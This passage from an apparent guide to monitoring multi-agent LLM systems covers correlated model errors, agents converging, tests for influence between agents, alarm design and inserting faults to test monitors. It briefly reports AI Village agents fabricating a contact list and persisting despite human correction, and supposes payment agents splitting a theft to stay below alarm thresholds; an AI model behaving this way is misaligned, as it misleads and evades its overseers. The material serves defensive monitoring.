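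An analyst can also estimate r from the variance of the total, because dividing it by the variance expected from independent agents gives 1 + (n − 1)r. This can be very misleading if the cases have different right answers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on each software package. The number of "yes" votes had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 for independent votes, which suggests that the five models were equivalent to 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent ones. But five perfect models would all vote "yes" on every relevant package and "no" on the rest, so the same calculation would give them an effective number of 1.

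*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by comparing only items with the same true answer. It still finds that 10 repeated ratings from one model are equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from 10 ratings to 20 raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

### Correlated errors between different models

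Recent measurements suggest that replacing some of the shop's reviewers with agents on another model will help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2.

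All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges with an effective number of 1.9.

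Some of this correlation comes from hard items. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within the groups, which left a correlation of only 0.06. This could understate the effect of difficulty, because people and models may find different items hard. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, and these had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. Because the draws were independent, differences between items must account for the whole reduction from ten. Difficulty therefore seems to explain part of the models' correlation but probably not most of it.

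*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to the agreement between accurate models, because they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

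This measure works only if there are several ways to be wrong. If the shop's reviewers can only approve or refuse, two reviewers that are both wrong always give the same answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

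*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all reasonably give an event a 70% chance will all have the same error if it doesn't happen.

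### Experiments on spontaneous agreement

These studies compared models that did not interact with each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examined how agents converge through interaction by having groups of 24 agents play the naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent had a memory of its last five turns, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group.

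With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15. In further tests, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed. When a group reaches agreement, the entropy of its choices falls from at most 3.3 bits to zero. Some convergence is unsurprising because the game rewards each pair for matching.

More important for monitoring, groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents had shown no significant preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced this in a version with two letters, M and Q. Agents almost always repeated a choice that had matched and changed one that had not. By their third turn, however, they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. After one pair of failed turns, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the swapped version they chose Q only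 45% of the time. Over many turns, such differences pushed the group towards M. Testing agents with empty memories would not have revealed this preference, although the agents may also have had an initial bias too small for the statistical test to detect.

The study of about 1,000 agents that attracted press attention in August 2026 removed the reward. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again, about ten times per agent in all. If N₊ agents hold one opinion and N₋ the other, the level of agreement is

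C = |m|, where m = (N₊ − N₋) / N.

For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same curve,

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

which physicists also use to describe how atoms in a magnet align. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores this and chooses at random, while one with β = 3 joins the majority 77% of the time. Rapid, complete agreement requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

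Groups of 50 agents agreed completely in all 20 runs when they ran on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, and in none when they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku. For most models, β fell as groups grew, which implies a maximum group size for agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this maximum at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. They tested GPT-4 Turbo directly with 1,000 agents only once, and all these models are now old.

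Agreement among agents can also make a total vary much more. If 1,000 agents choose independently between two equally likely options, the number choosing the first has a standard deviation of about 16. If they always agree, and choose each option half the time, the standard deviation is 500.

The agents described in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) had no memory, reward or right answer, so their situation differed from real tasks in important ways. Öz quotes De Marzo as saying that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

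In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied groups of up to 30 agents on questions with right answers. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing either the other agents' answers, only its own previous answer, or answers to unrelated questions. On hard arithmetic problems, groups of 30 agents that saw one another's answers ended with an effective number of 1.8 different answers (2^H), while groups in the other two conditions ended with about 6.

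Contact therefore made the answers more alike, but it did not improve accuracy more than letting agents see only their own answers. Accuracy rose from 10% to about 26% with contact and to 28% without it. The groups that had talked mostly agreed on wrong answers. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 before any contact, so contact could raise it very little.

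Mixing three model families improved matters modestly. On the arithmetic problems, it raised the estimated ceiling on the effective number from 1.8 to 2.9.

### Choices that change the measurement

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, an agent's repeated answers will be nearly identical, even if they would vary at a higher setting. A supplier that changes the default temperature could therefore make agents seem to converge or diverge. Correlations between models may be less sensitive to temperature. When Kohli raised it from 0 to 0.5, the average error correlation stayed at 0.39. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

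Similarity scores for free text need a suitable comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to over 70 models, 50 times each. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. These figures look dramatic because answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

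Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a style. Using the same embedding model, they found that answers expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The lowest average similarities between models are therefore about what different ideas would produce. However, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains. Neither study has a human baseline, so nobody yet knows whether people's answers to these requests would vary more.

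A fixed threshold such as 0.8 also means different things in different embedding models, because they place texts on different scales. Comparisons over time depend less on the choice of model. The four embedding models that Bridgeford and Helm tried ranked periods of change almost identically. The shop should therefore keep one embedding model and compare each month with its own baseline.

Even then, text vectors can reflect wording more than meaning. "Approve, the photograph is enough" and "Do not approve, the photograph is not enough" may have similar vectors, although the shop pays the customer only in the first case. Vectors can also become more varied when the ideas barely do. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors in the style of a startling poet, the number of directions in which the text vectors spread out rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only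 from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could explain. The shop can reduce these problems by extracting the decision and the main reason from each text and calculating the entropy of each separately. If a language model does the extraction, a person should check a sample.

An effective number should also be reported with the largest share. Among Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors for time that made a single comparison, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were divided among many other comparisons. The effective number was 1.9, close to the 2 that two equally popular metaphors would give.

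The choice of test cases affects the result as much as the choice of formula. If the shop replaces ten ambiguous cases with ten clear ones, its reviewers will seem to converge although they have not changed. The shop should keep the mix of difficulty constant and include enough borderline cases that reviewers could disagree.

### Why agreement alone does not reveal its cause

If the reviewers disagree on fewer test cases than a month ago, the shop may have clarified its rules so that more reviewers now find the right answer, the reviewers may have read the same remark in the shared notes, or the supplier may have updated their model. Any of these would produce the same fall in variation.

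Checking the reviewers' outputs against known answers can help explain why they have become alike. If the reviewers now agree on wrong answers, better judgement is not the explanation. They may also have copied the right answers from each other, in which case the next mistake could spread in the same way. Running the reviewers in isolation, as for the baseline, can help show whether they agree because they copy each other or because they share a model.

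### Groups that split into two camps

Agents can also become more alike with little change in the group's overall variance. Suppose 20 reviewers each propose a goodwill payment for the same late parcel, and their proposals are $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $20, with a variance of 33. A month later, ten reviewers propose $5 and ten propose $16. The variance is still 30, but the effective number of different proposals has fallen from 20 to 2.

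The total variance is the average variance within the camps plus the variance between the camps' averages. If the lower ten and upper ten proposals formed the two camps, the variance within them fell from 8 to 0 and the variance between them rose from 25 to 30. De Marzo and colleagues produced a similar pattern with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B. When a group failed to agree, the researchers separated the supporters of the two opinions and had each camp start again with a new choice. The camps kept splitting until they were small enough to agree among themselves. A measure of agreement across all 150 agents could have stayed low while each small group became uniform.

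To catch this, the shop can plot the individual answers as well as their variance, and calculate the variance within each suspected camp. Any set of answers can be split into a high half and a low half, so the shop should then test the same two camps on new cases. If reviewers that agreed on late parcels also agree on damaged kettles, and still differ from the other camp, the split is probably real.

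## Telling interaction apart from a shared cause

Suppose the refund shop's probe questions show that reviewers are starting to accept a photograph in place of a receipt. From Monday to Sunday, the number who do so is 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 17 and finally all 20. Copying would explain this curve. If every reviewer reads a remark by one randomly chosen colleague each day, and adopts the new rule whenever that colleague has, the expected numbers are about the same. But the supplier may instead be moving the reviewers in stages to a new version of their model that accepts photographs. Switching 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 3 reviewers on the seven days would produce exactly the same curve, even if no reviewer had read anything written by another.

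Only the copying would be emergent behaviour. It also needs a different repair, because deleting a remark from the shared notes could stop the copying but would not reverse a change caused by a new model. Outside events can also make agents change together, as the pandemic did with Bridgeford and Helm's simulated politicians, who never talked to each other.

Ashery and colleagues' naming game, in which groups of agents settled on a shared letter, has prompted a similar dispute. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models' training data could explain the result. All copies of a model share that data, so it is a common cause that nobody can remove. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's group points to findings that it attributes to the dynamics of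 the population, such as the collective bias. If two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more of them cannot show which is right. The most convincing tests therefore change something in the system, but simpler tests can rule out many explanations first.

### Conditioning on known inputs and versions

On Friday, 12 of the 20 reviewers accept photographs. The shop can look up which model version each of them runs on.

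| Explanation | Reviewers on the new version | Reviewers on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The update is the cause | 12 of 12 accept | 0 of 8 accept |
| Reviewers copy one another, whatever their version | About 7 of 12 accept | About 5 of 8 accept |

If any reviewer on the old version accepts photographs, the update can't be the whole explanation. The same comparison works for prompts, tools and types of request, but only if the shop has recorded them.

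Holding too much constant can also hide real influence. Suppose reviewers accept photographs after reading version 19 of the shared notes. If the analyst compares only reviewers that have read version 19, they all behave alike and the influence seems to vanish. The notes are an input, but reviewers also affect one another through them. An analyst should therefore hold constant only the inputs that come from outside the group.

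### Groups assembled from different runs

Surrogate data are artificial data that keep every feature of the real data except the one under test. To remove interaction, the shop replays the same week 20 times with the same cases and update timetable. It then forms a mixed group by taking reviewer 1 from the first replay, reviewer 2 from the second, and so on. The members of a mixed group had the same inputs but never exchanged messages with each other.

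If two reviewers agree on 90% of borderline cases in real groups and 70% in mixed groups, the shared model and cases account for the 70%. The other 20 percentage points come from something that differs between runs. That could be a remark in the notes or a database fault in one replay, so the inputs have to match across replays.

The test can't detect copying that always leads to the same rule, because every replay then ends with that rule and the mixed groups agree as much as the real ones. So the shop should also compare both kinds of group with reviewers that worked in isolation.

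### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what the second agent's own past already reveals. For agents Y and X,

T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ),

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, in bits, once B is known.

Suppose reviewer 7 is strict or lenient each hour at random, and reviewer 12 repeats reviewer 7's last choice 90% of the time. Reviewer 12's own past does not help predict its next choice, so the uncertainty about that choice is 1 bit. Knowing reviewer 7's last choice reduces it to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split. The transfer entropy from 7 to 12 is 0.53 bits, and the transfer entropy from 12 to 7 is zero.

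Now suppose that neither reviewer reads the other, but both follow a bulletin that reaches reviewer 12 an hour late. The data look the same, and the transfer entropy is again 0.53 bits. Transfer entropy measures prediction, so it shows influence only if the analyst has excluded common causes.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual permutation test, which shuffles one agent's whole history, can detect influence where there is none. They trained simple agents that learn by trial and error, then paired agents from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. The test should have raised a false alarm for about 5% of pairs, but it did so for practically all of them.

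The cause was drift. All the agents experimented less as training went on, so one agent's behaviour indicated roughly how far training had progressed and therefore how the other agent would behave. Shuffling the whole history removes this shared trend, which makes the real pair look connected by comparison.

| Treatment of the drift | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination race |
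|---|---|---|
| None, shuffle the whole history | 100% | 99.95% |
| None, shift the whole history in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Drop the early rounds | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks roughly preserves when each round happened, so early rounds stay early. But with four learners in the social dilemma instead of one, even this method gave false alarms for 9.8% of pairs. Ignoring weak links would not have helped, because the false links were often as strong as real ones.

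A staged model update causes the same kind of drift at the shop, so the shop should shuffle its data within each day. But a rule that spreads over a week is also a slow drift, so this method may discard it. For one kind of slow influence, Papadopoulos and Psannis detected 43% of real links by shuffling within blocks and 58% by dropping the early rounds.

They also added agents that ignored everything they read. Any influence a test finds on such an agent must be a false positive, so a team can check its method within a single run.

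The amount of data needed depends on how finely the analyst divides behaviour. With two categories and n time steps, chance produces an average of about 1.4/n bits, and the 5% significance threshold is about 4.3/n bits. With twenty hourly records, an analyst can therefore detect only a strong link, above about 0.2 bits. Detecting a link of T bits with 80% probability requires about 7/T steps, or 140 steps for 0.05 bits. With four categories, the average produced by chance is 18 times as large. Testing 380 ordered pairs of reviewers at the 5% level would flag about 19 pairs by chance.

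Free text has no ready-made categories, so *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses language models to estimate transfer entropy for the meaning of messages. *CASPIAN* (2026), a monitor for attacks that spread between agents, estimates transfer entropy separately for channels such as messages, memory and tools. *CASPIAN* uses "causal influence" to mean prediction given the agents' history, so a high value is a reason to test for causation, not proof of it.

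### Replaying a run with one change

To test directly whether a remark caused a behaviour, the team restores the agents' memories, the shared notes and the databases to their state just before the remark appeared. It then runs the workflow several times with the remark and several times without it. If the reviewers all come to accept photographs in 14 of 17 replays with the remark and in two of 17 without it, the remark is a cause. For a suspected feedback loop, the team can cut one arrow and check whether the work the loop generates stops, which tests an estimate of loop gain.

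Delaying a message disrupts the system less than deleting it, because everyone still receives the same information eventually. If the team holds the remark back for two days and the reviewers' behaviour changes two days later than it did before, the remark is the likely cause, since the delay would not have affected the timing of a model update.

Isolating one agent from the others tests all channels of interaction at once, including those nobody has listed, as long as the isolation is complete. If an isolated reviewer agent still changes its behaviour on the day of its update, the change did not require interaction with the other agents.

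The team can also swap a partner instead of removing it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) pairs each model with a copy of itself, then with a different model, and subtracts the first result from the second. By this measure, Claude Haiku shifted its partners towards boldface formatting and phrases that end a conversation. With an open model, the team can also leave a message in the prompt but block the model's attention to it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares this method with deleting the message.

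### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Transfer entropy measures information flow from one sender to one receiver. Riedl uses partial information decomposition, which describes how the information in two sources combines. For example, if two payment agents can both pay the same customer, an analyst might combine their logs to determine whether the customer received exactly one payment.

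- The information is redundant if both logs record the number of payments, because either log is enough.
- It is unique if only one log records the number.
- It is synergistic if each log records only its own agent's payments and each agent pays half the cases at random. Neither log alone gives any clue, but together they settle the question.

The total is the sum of the parts:

I(A, B; T) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

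Here I is the reduction in uncertainty about T from knowing A and B. In the last case, I is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. The two agents pay at random and never interact, so the synergy comes entirely from the definition of a correct result. Synergy is therefore evidence of interaction only when it exceeds the synergy in suitable surrogate data.

Riedl tested for synergy in a guessing game with ten agents. Each picks a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents see only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. If all ten guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so most targets require different guesses.

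Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the instructions. The persona prompt added an invented character for each agent, and the third prompt also added an instruction to think about what others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

Riedl first measured how much two agents' current guesses reveal jointly, but not separately, about their next guesses. About 32% of groups had significantly more of this synergy than shuffled data, compared with 5% expected by chance. Riedl then tested whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions does. Only 3.5% of groups passed this test individually, although the combined evidence from all of them was very strong. This matters for monitoring because a company usually has one group to judge, not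 600.

A third measure, for sets of three agents, suggested that only the prompt about other agents made groups' errors predictable from their members' guesses. The guesses of pairs predicted the errors as well as those of triplets did, so Riedl attributes the result to alignment between pairs rather than a more complex pattern.

Riedl used two kinds of shuffling to find out where the structure comes from. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the total but removes lasting roles. Rearranging blocks of rounds disrupts how agents adapt to one another over time. All the agents also received the same feedback in each round, which is a shared cause. To account for it, Riedl subtracted either a linear trend or the behaviour of imaginary agents that search for the number without considering anyone else. The choice between these two corrections can reverse the result, as the p-values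 for synergy between pairs show.

| Analysis | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in two levels, linear trend removed | Significant | Significant | 0.099 |
| Guesses in three levels, linear trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Guesses in three levels, imaginary agents as baseline | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the last analysis the stricter one and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. Changing the formulas for redundancy and entropy also affects the results, reducing the share of groups with significant synergy from 32% to 20%.

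Sparse data are hard to avoid. The current and next guesses of two agents can combine in 16 ways with two levels and 81 ways with three. Seeing each combination five times on average would take about 80 rounds with two levels and 400 with three, but 23% of the groups finished before round ten. The method is therefore better suited to agents that repeat a simple choice hundreds of times than to workflows with a few long messages.

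### Changing what agents can see

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) provides stronger evidence of interaction because it tests an intervention. Ten copies of a small Qwen model played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past actions. The rules and payoffs stayed the same, and the agents could not send messages. The table compares average group scores from 12 runs of each setting.

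| Game | No links | All 90 links | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown option or take a safe reward | 1,823 | 2,031 | +11% |
| Guess numbers that add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 | Error falls by 34% |
| Hunt a stag, which needs all ten agents, or a hare | 2,082 | 2,408 | No clear trend |
| Contribute to a shared fund | 9,299 | 5,514 | −41% |
| Contribute to a fund that pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −23% |
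| Go to a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded | 192 | 125 | −35% |

Seeing other agents either helped or made no clear difference when agents gained by doing what was good for the group. It did harm when they could gain at the group's expense, as when they copied one another's low contributions to the fund. The effect did not change steadily with the number of links. In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and then dropped again. A team that tested only zero and 70 links would have concluded that links don't matter.

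Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of links at 40 and changed only which agents saw which. Two tight clusters joined by a bridge scored lowest in the last three games, 13–33% below the best arrangement.

They then examined individual moves. In the number game, an agent's next guess was 0.49 higher when the average guess of the agents it could see was one higher, compared with 0.14 for agents it could not see. The unseen agents are a good control because they run on the same model and receive the same feedback. In the bar game, agents reacted more strongly to the ones they could *not* see, probably because everyone received the same attendance figure, so that result is weaker evidence of influence between individual agents.

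The experiment used one small model, and the researchers adjusted the games in pilot runs until information could affect the results. The experiment shows that observation can change group behaviour, but its percentages can't be generalised to other systems.

### Cutting a link also changes the task

An agent that receives no messages also has a shorter prompt and less to remember, which could change its behaviour whatever the messages contained. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) measured this effect in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave groups of eight identical agents private briefs about dividing a budget and had them answer a short personality questionnaire twice. Between the questionnaires, some groups talked for 30 rounds and some did nothing. In a third condition, each agent reasoned alone for 30 rounds, with as many model calls as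 the agents that talked. The table gives the average change in answers, summed over five traits.

| Between the questionnaires | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Talking | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Talking increased the change by about 0.9 compared with doing nothing, but reasoning alone produced about three-quarters of that increase. Chance could explain the rest (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Without the reasoning-alone condition, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of conversation, when it may come mostly from working on the subject for a long time.

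The objection is therefore sound, but better controls can address it. The shop can replace the remark about photographs with an equally long remark about something else, rather than deleting it. Delaying the message or swapping the partner also keeps the task similar, as does Ilami and Heydari's comparison with a fixed number of links.

### Replays differ even without a change

Two replays of the same week will differ even if the team changes nothing, so one replay with a link and one without prove very little. Once the team has measured this ordinary variation for its baseline, it can work out how many replays of each kind it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at a 5% false alarm rate, each condition needs roughly

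n = 16 / d²

replays, where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation between ordinary replays. The table assumes that refusals vary by six between replays of the same cases, and includes a small correction for short series.

| Change in refusals when the team cuts the link | d | Replays with the link | Replays without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 64 | 64 |
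| 1.5 | 0.25 | About 250 | About 250 |

The number of runs also limits how low the p-value can be. A permutation test on three runs of each kind has only 20 possible arrangements, so its two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues note about some of their own comparisons. With four of each kind, the minimum is 0.03. Their main comparison had eight runs with conversation and five without, which was enough because run averages varied little. In the grants task, all eight averages with conversation were higher than the highest of the five without.

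As with Emergence World, more agents per run cannot replace more runs. In Zheng and colleagues' data, treating the eight agents in a group as independent would have overstated the sample size by a factor of up to 1.9.

### Synergy is neither good nor bad in itself

A team cannot decide whether to intervene from a high synergy score alone, because both useful and harmful coordination can produce one. Two payment agents might take turns so that each customer receives one payment, or they might split a large theft into payments too small to attract attention. In Riedl's experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this as agents making different contributions to a shared goal. That result concerns success at the agents' own task, which could itself be harmful. The shop therefore has to judge harm separately, for example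 by counting the decisions that human employees reverse.

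## Setting alarms, testing the monitors and handling an alert

The refund shop now has charts for refusals, costs, returned cases, messages between agents, disagreement among reviewers and many other measures. Each chart has its own false alarm rate, and the staff have to handle the alarms from all of them.

### Limits for many charts

Suppose the shop checks 20 charts every hour with limits of three standard deviations. If the charted values are independent and normally distributed, each check has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the shop gets 20 × 24 × 0.0027, or about 1.3 false alarms a day. Getting only one a month requires a chance of one in 14,400 per check, or limits of about four standard deviations.

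Wider limits delay detection, because raising the limit by one standard deviation has the same effect as making the change one standard deviation smaller. The table shows the average delay on a single chart. The last column is for a CUSUM, which adds up small deviations. Its limit h is about 8.4 instead of the usual 5, so that 20 charts together also raise one false alarm a month.

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Limits of three | Limits of four | CUSUM |
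|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | 31 days | 17 hours |
| 2 | 6 hours | 44 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The wider limits delay detection of a large, sudden change by an hour and of a small change by a month, so the shop should use a CUSUM wherever it expects small, lasting changes.

Many programs offer extra alarm rules, such as one that triggers when two of three successive values are far from the mean. According to SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, using all eight common rules cuts the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 44 checks to about ten. But false alarms then come every 88 checks instead of every 370, which would mean more than five a day on the shop's 20 charts. A CUSUM with the usual limit is about as fast and raises far fewer false alarms.

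Some charts do not need hourly checks. The shop refuses about eight requests in an average hour, and a rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 23% adds only one more. If the shop checked all 20 charts once a day, three-standard-deviation limits would give a false alarm about every 19 days. The shop can save hourly checks for problems that grow within a day, such as a runaway loop.

Most alarms can be false even when the limits are strict. If the charts raise one false alarm a month and detect one real problem every three months, three out of four alarms are false.

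### Grouping alarms

A runaway loop would increase returns, steps, durations, costs and messages between the research and decision agents. Staff should receive one alert covering all five charts, which the shop could produce by grouping alarms that come from the same workflow within two hours. The alert should still name every chart, because two unrelated faults can start on the same afternoon.

The shop can also raise an alert only when two charts exceed three standard deviations in the same hour. With 20 independent charts, this rule gives about one false alert a month, the same as alerting when any single chart exceeds four standard deviations. For a fault that moves five charts by two standard deviations each, the average delay is 5.5 hours with the two-chart rule and 9.2 hours with the four-standard-deviation limit. The two-chart rule misses a fault that moves only one chart, however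 large the movement, so the shop also needs a very wide limit for single charts.

Charts of costs and steps measure nearly the same thing, so they often exceed their limits together by chance. If neither ever exceeded its limit without the other, that pair alone would raise a false alert every 15 days. A better rule is to raise an alert only when two charts that use different data, such as one of outcomes and one of messages, exceed their limits together.

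### Controlling the false discovery rate

After an alert, the shop may want to know which of its 20 reviewers have changed. Requiring a p-value of at most 0.5% for each keeps the chance of any false finding below 10%, but misses many real changes. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

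p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / n,

where k is the position in the list and q is the chosen rate. That finding and all those before it count as real.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.011, 0.018 and 0.04, and the others are above 0.1. With q = 10% and n = 20, the limits for the first five positions are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth value is the last one within its limit, so the shop investigates four reviewers. It would have investigated only two under the stricter rule.

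The procedure suits hourly alarms less well. It needs all the p-values at once, but live monitoring requires a decision before the next data arrive, as *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) explains. When nothing is wrong, every alarm is false, so if the shop applied the procedure to its charts each hour with q = 10%, it would have a false alarm in about 10% of those hours, or 2.4 times a day.

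Online methods deal with this by giving the monitor an error budget. In alpha-investing, each test uses part of the budget and each alarm restores some of it. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) applies online control to monitoring, and *e-GAI* (2025) develops a newer form of alpha-investing. If a system rarely fails, little of the budget is restored, so the alarm limits can become very strict. For the shop, a fixed number of false alarms a month is easier to set and to explain to staff.

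### Inserting faults

The calculations so far assume that the charts behave as the formulas predict. The shop can test this by inserting harmless faults and recording which monitors react and how long they take. It should use copies of its agents and a test bank account, mark the affected cases so they stay out of the baseline, and restore the shared notes afterwards.

| Fault | How the shop inserts it | Monitor that should react | Monitor that may miss it |
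|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated message | Deliver 5% of the research agent's files twice | Messages per case on that link | Split of results, unless agents pay twice |
| Forced loop | Have a reviewer return 50 cases six times each | Number of cases with more than 15 steps | Split of results |
| Shared wrong fact | Write in the notes that carrier C delivers on Sundays | Probe question about carrier C | Message counts |
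| Identical prompts | Give all reviewers the same sample cases, if they normally have different ones | Disagreement on test cases | Interaction graph |

Each fault needs several trials, because a monitor that detects it in nine out of ten trials could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Varying the size of the fault, for example by forcing loops on five, 20 and 50 cases, also shows the shop roughly how small a fault the monitor can detect.

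People still have to find the cause after an alarm, so the test should also measure how long that takes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for an invented supply chain. The testers insert one wrong sales figure and calculate what it costs as other agents order materials, overtime and transport. They then show the resulting plans to a manager and measure how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the wrong figure, which the paper calls the "time to discovery".

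When agents share a wrong fact, the shop should also measure how long they keep repeating it after a correction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

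Human reviewers need testing too. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the cases people are asked to approve, and comparing how many they catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If the shop's employees catch 18 of 20 errors when they have plenty of time but only 11 on a normal day, a lighter workload would probably help more than better training.

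Counting false alarms requires a period without inserted faults. Staff should investigate every alarm in this period, since some may be real. If the shop has no alarms for a month, the true rate could still be as high as three a month. Three months without an alarm would show that the rate is at most about one a month. Replaying old cases is faster, but the replays do not include new products, holidays or other changes that will affect the live system.

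### Why inserted faults are easier to detect

A monitor that detects every inserted fault may still miss behaviour that nobody foresaw. People insert faults they can imagine, and often choose ones that their monitors measure. Inserted faults also start at full size at a known time, whereas unwanted behaviour may develop among agents over several weeks, slowly enough for a moving baseline to absorb it. Reid and colleagues (2025) add that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only after agents have adapted to one another.

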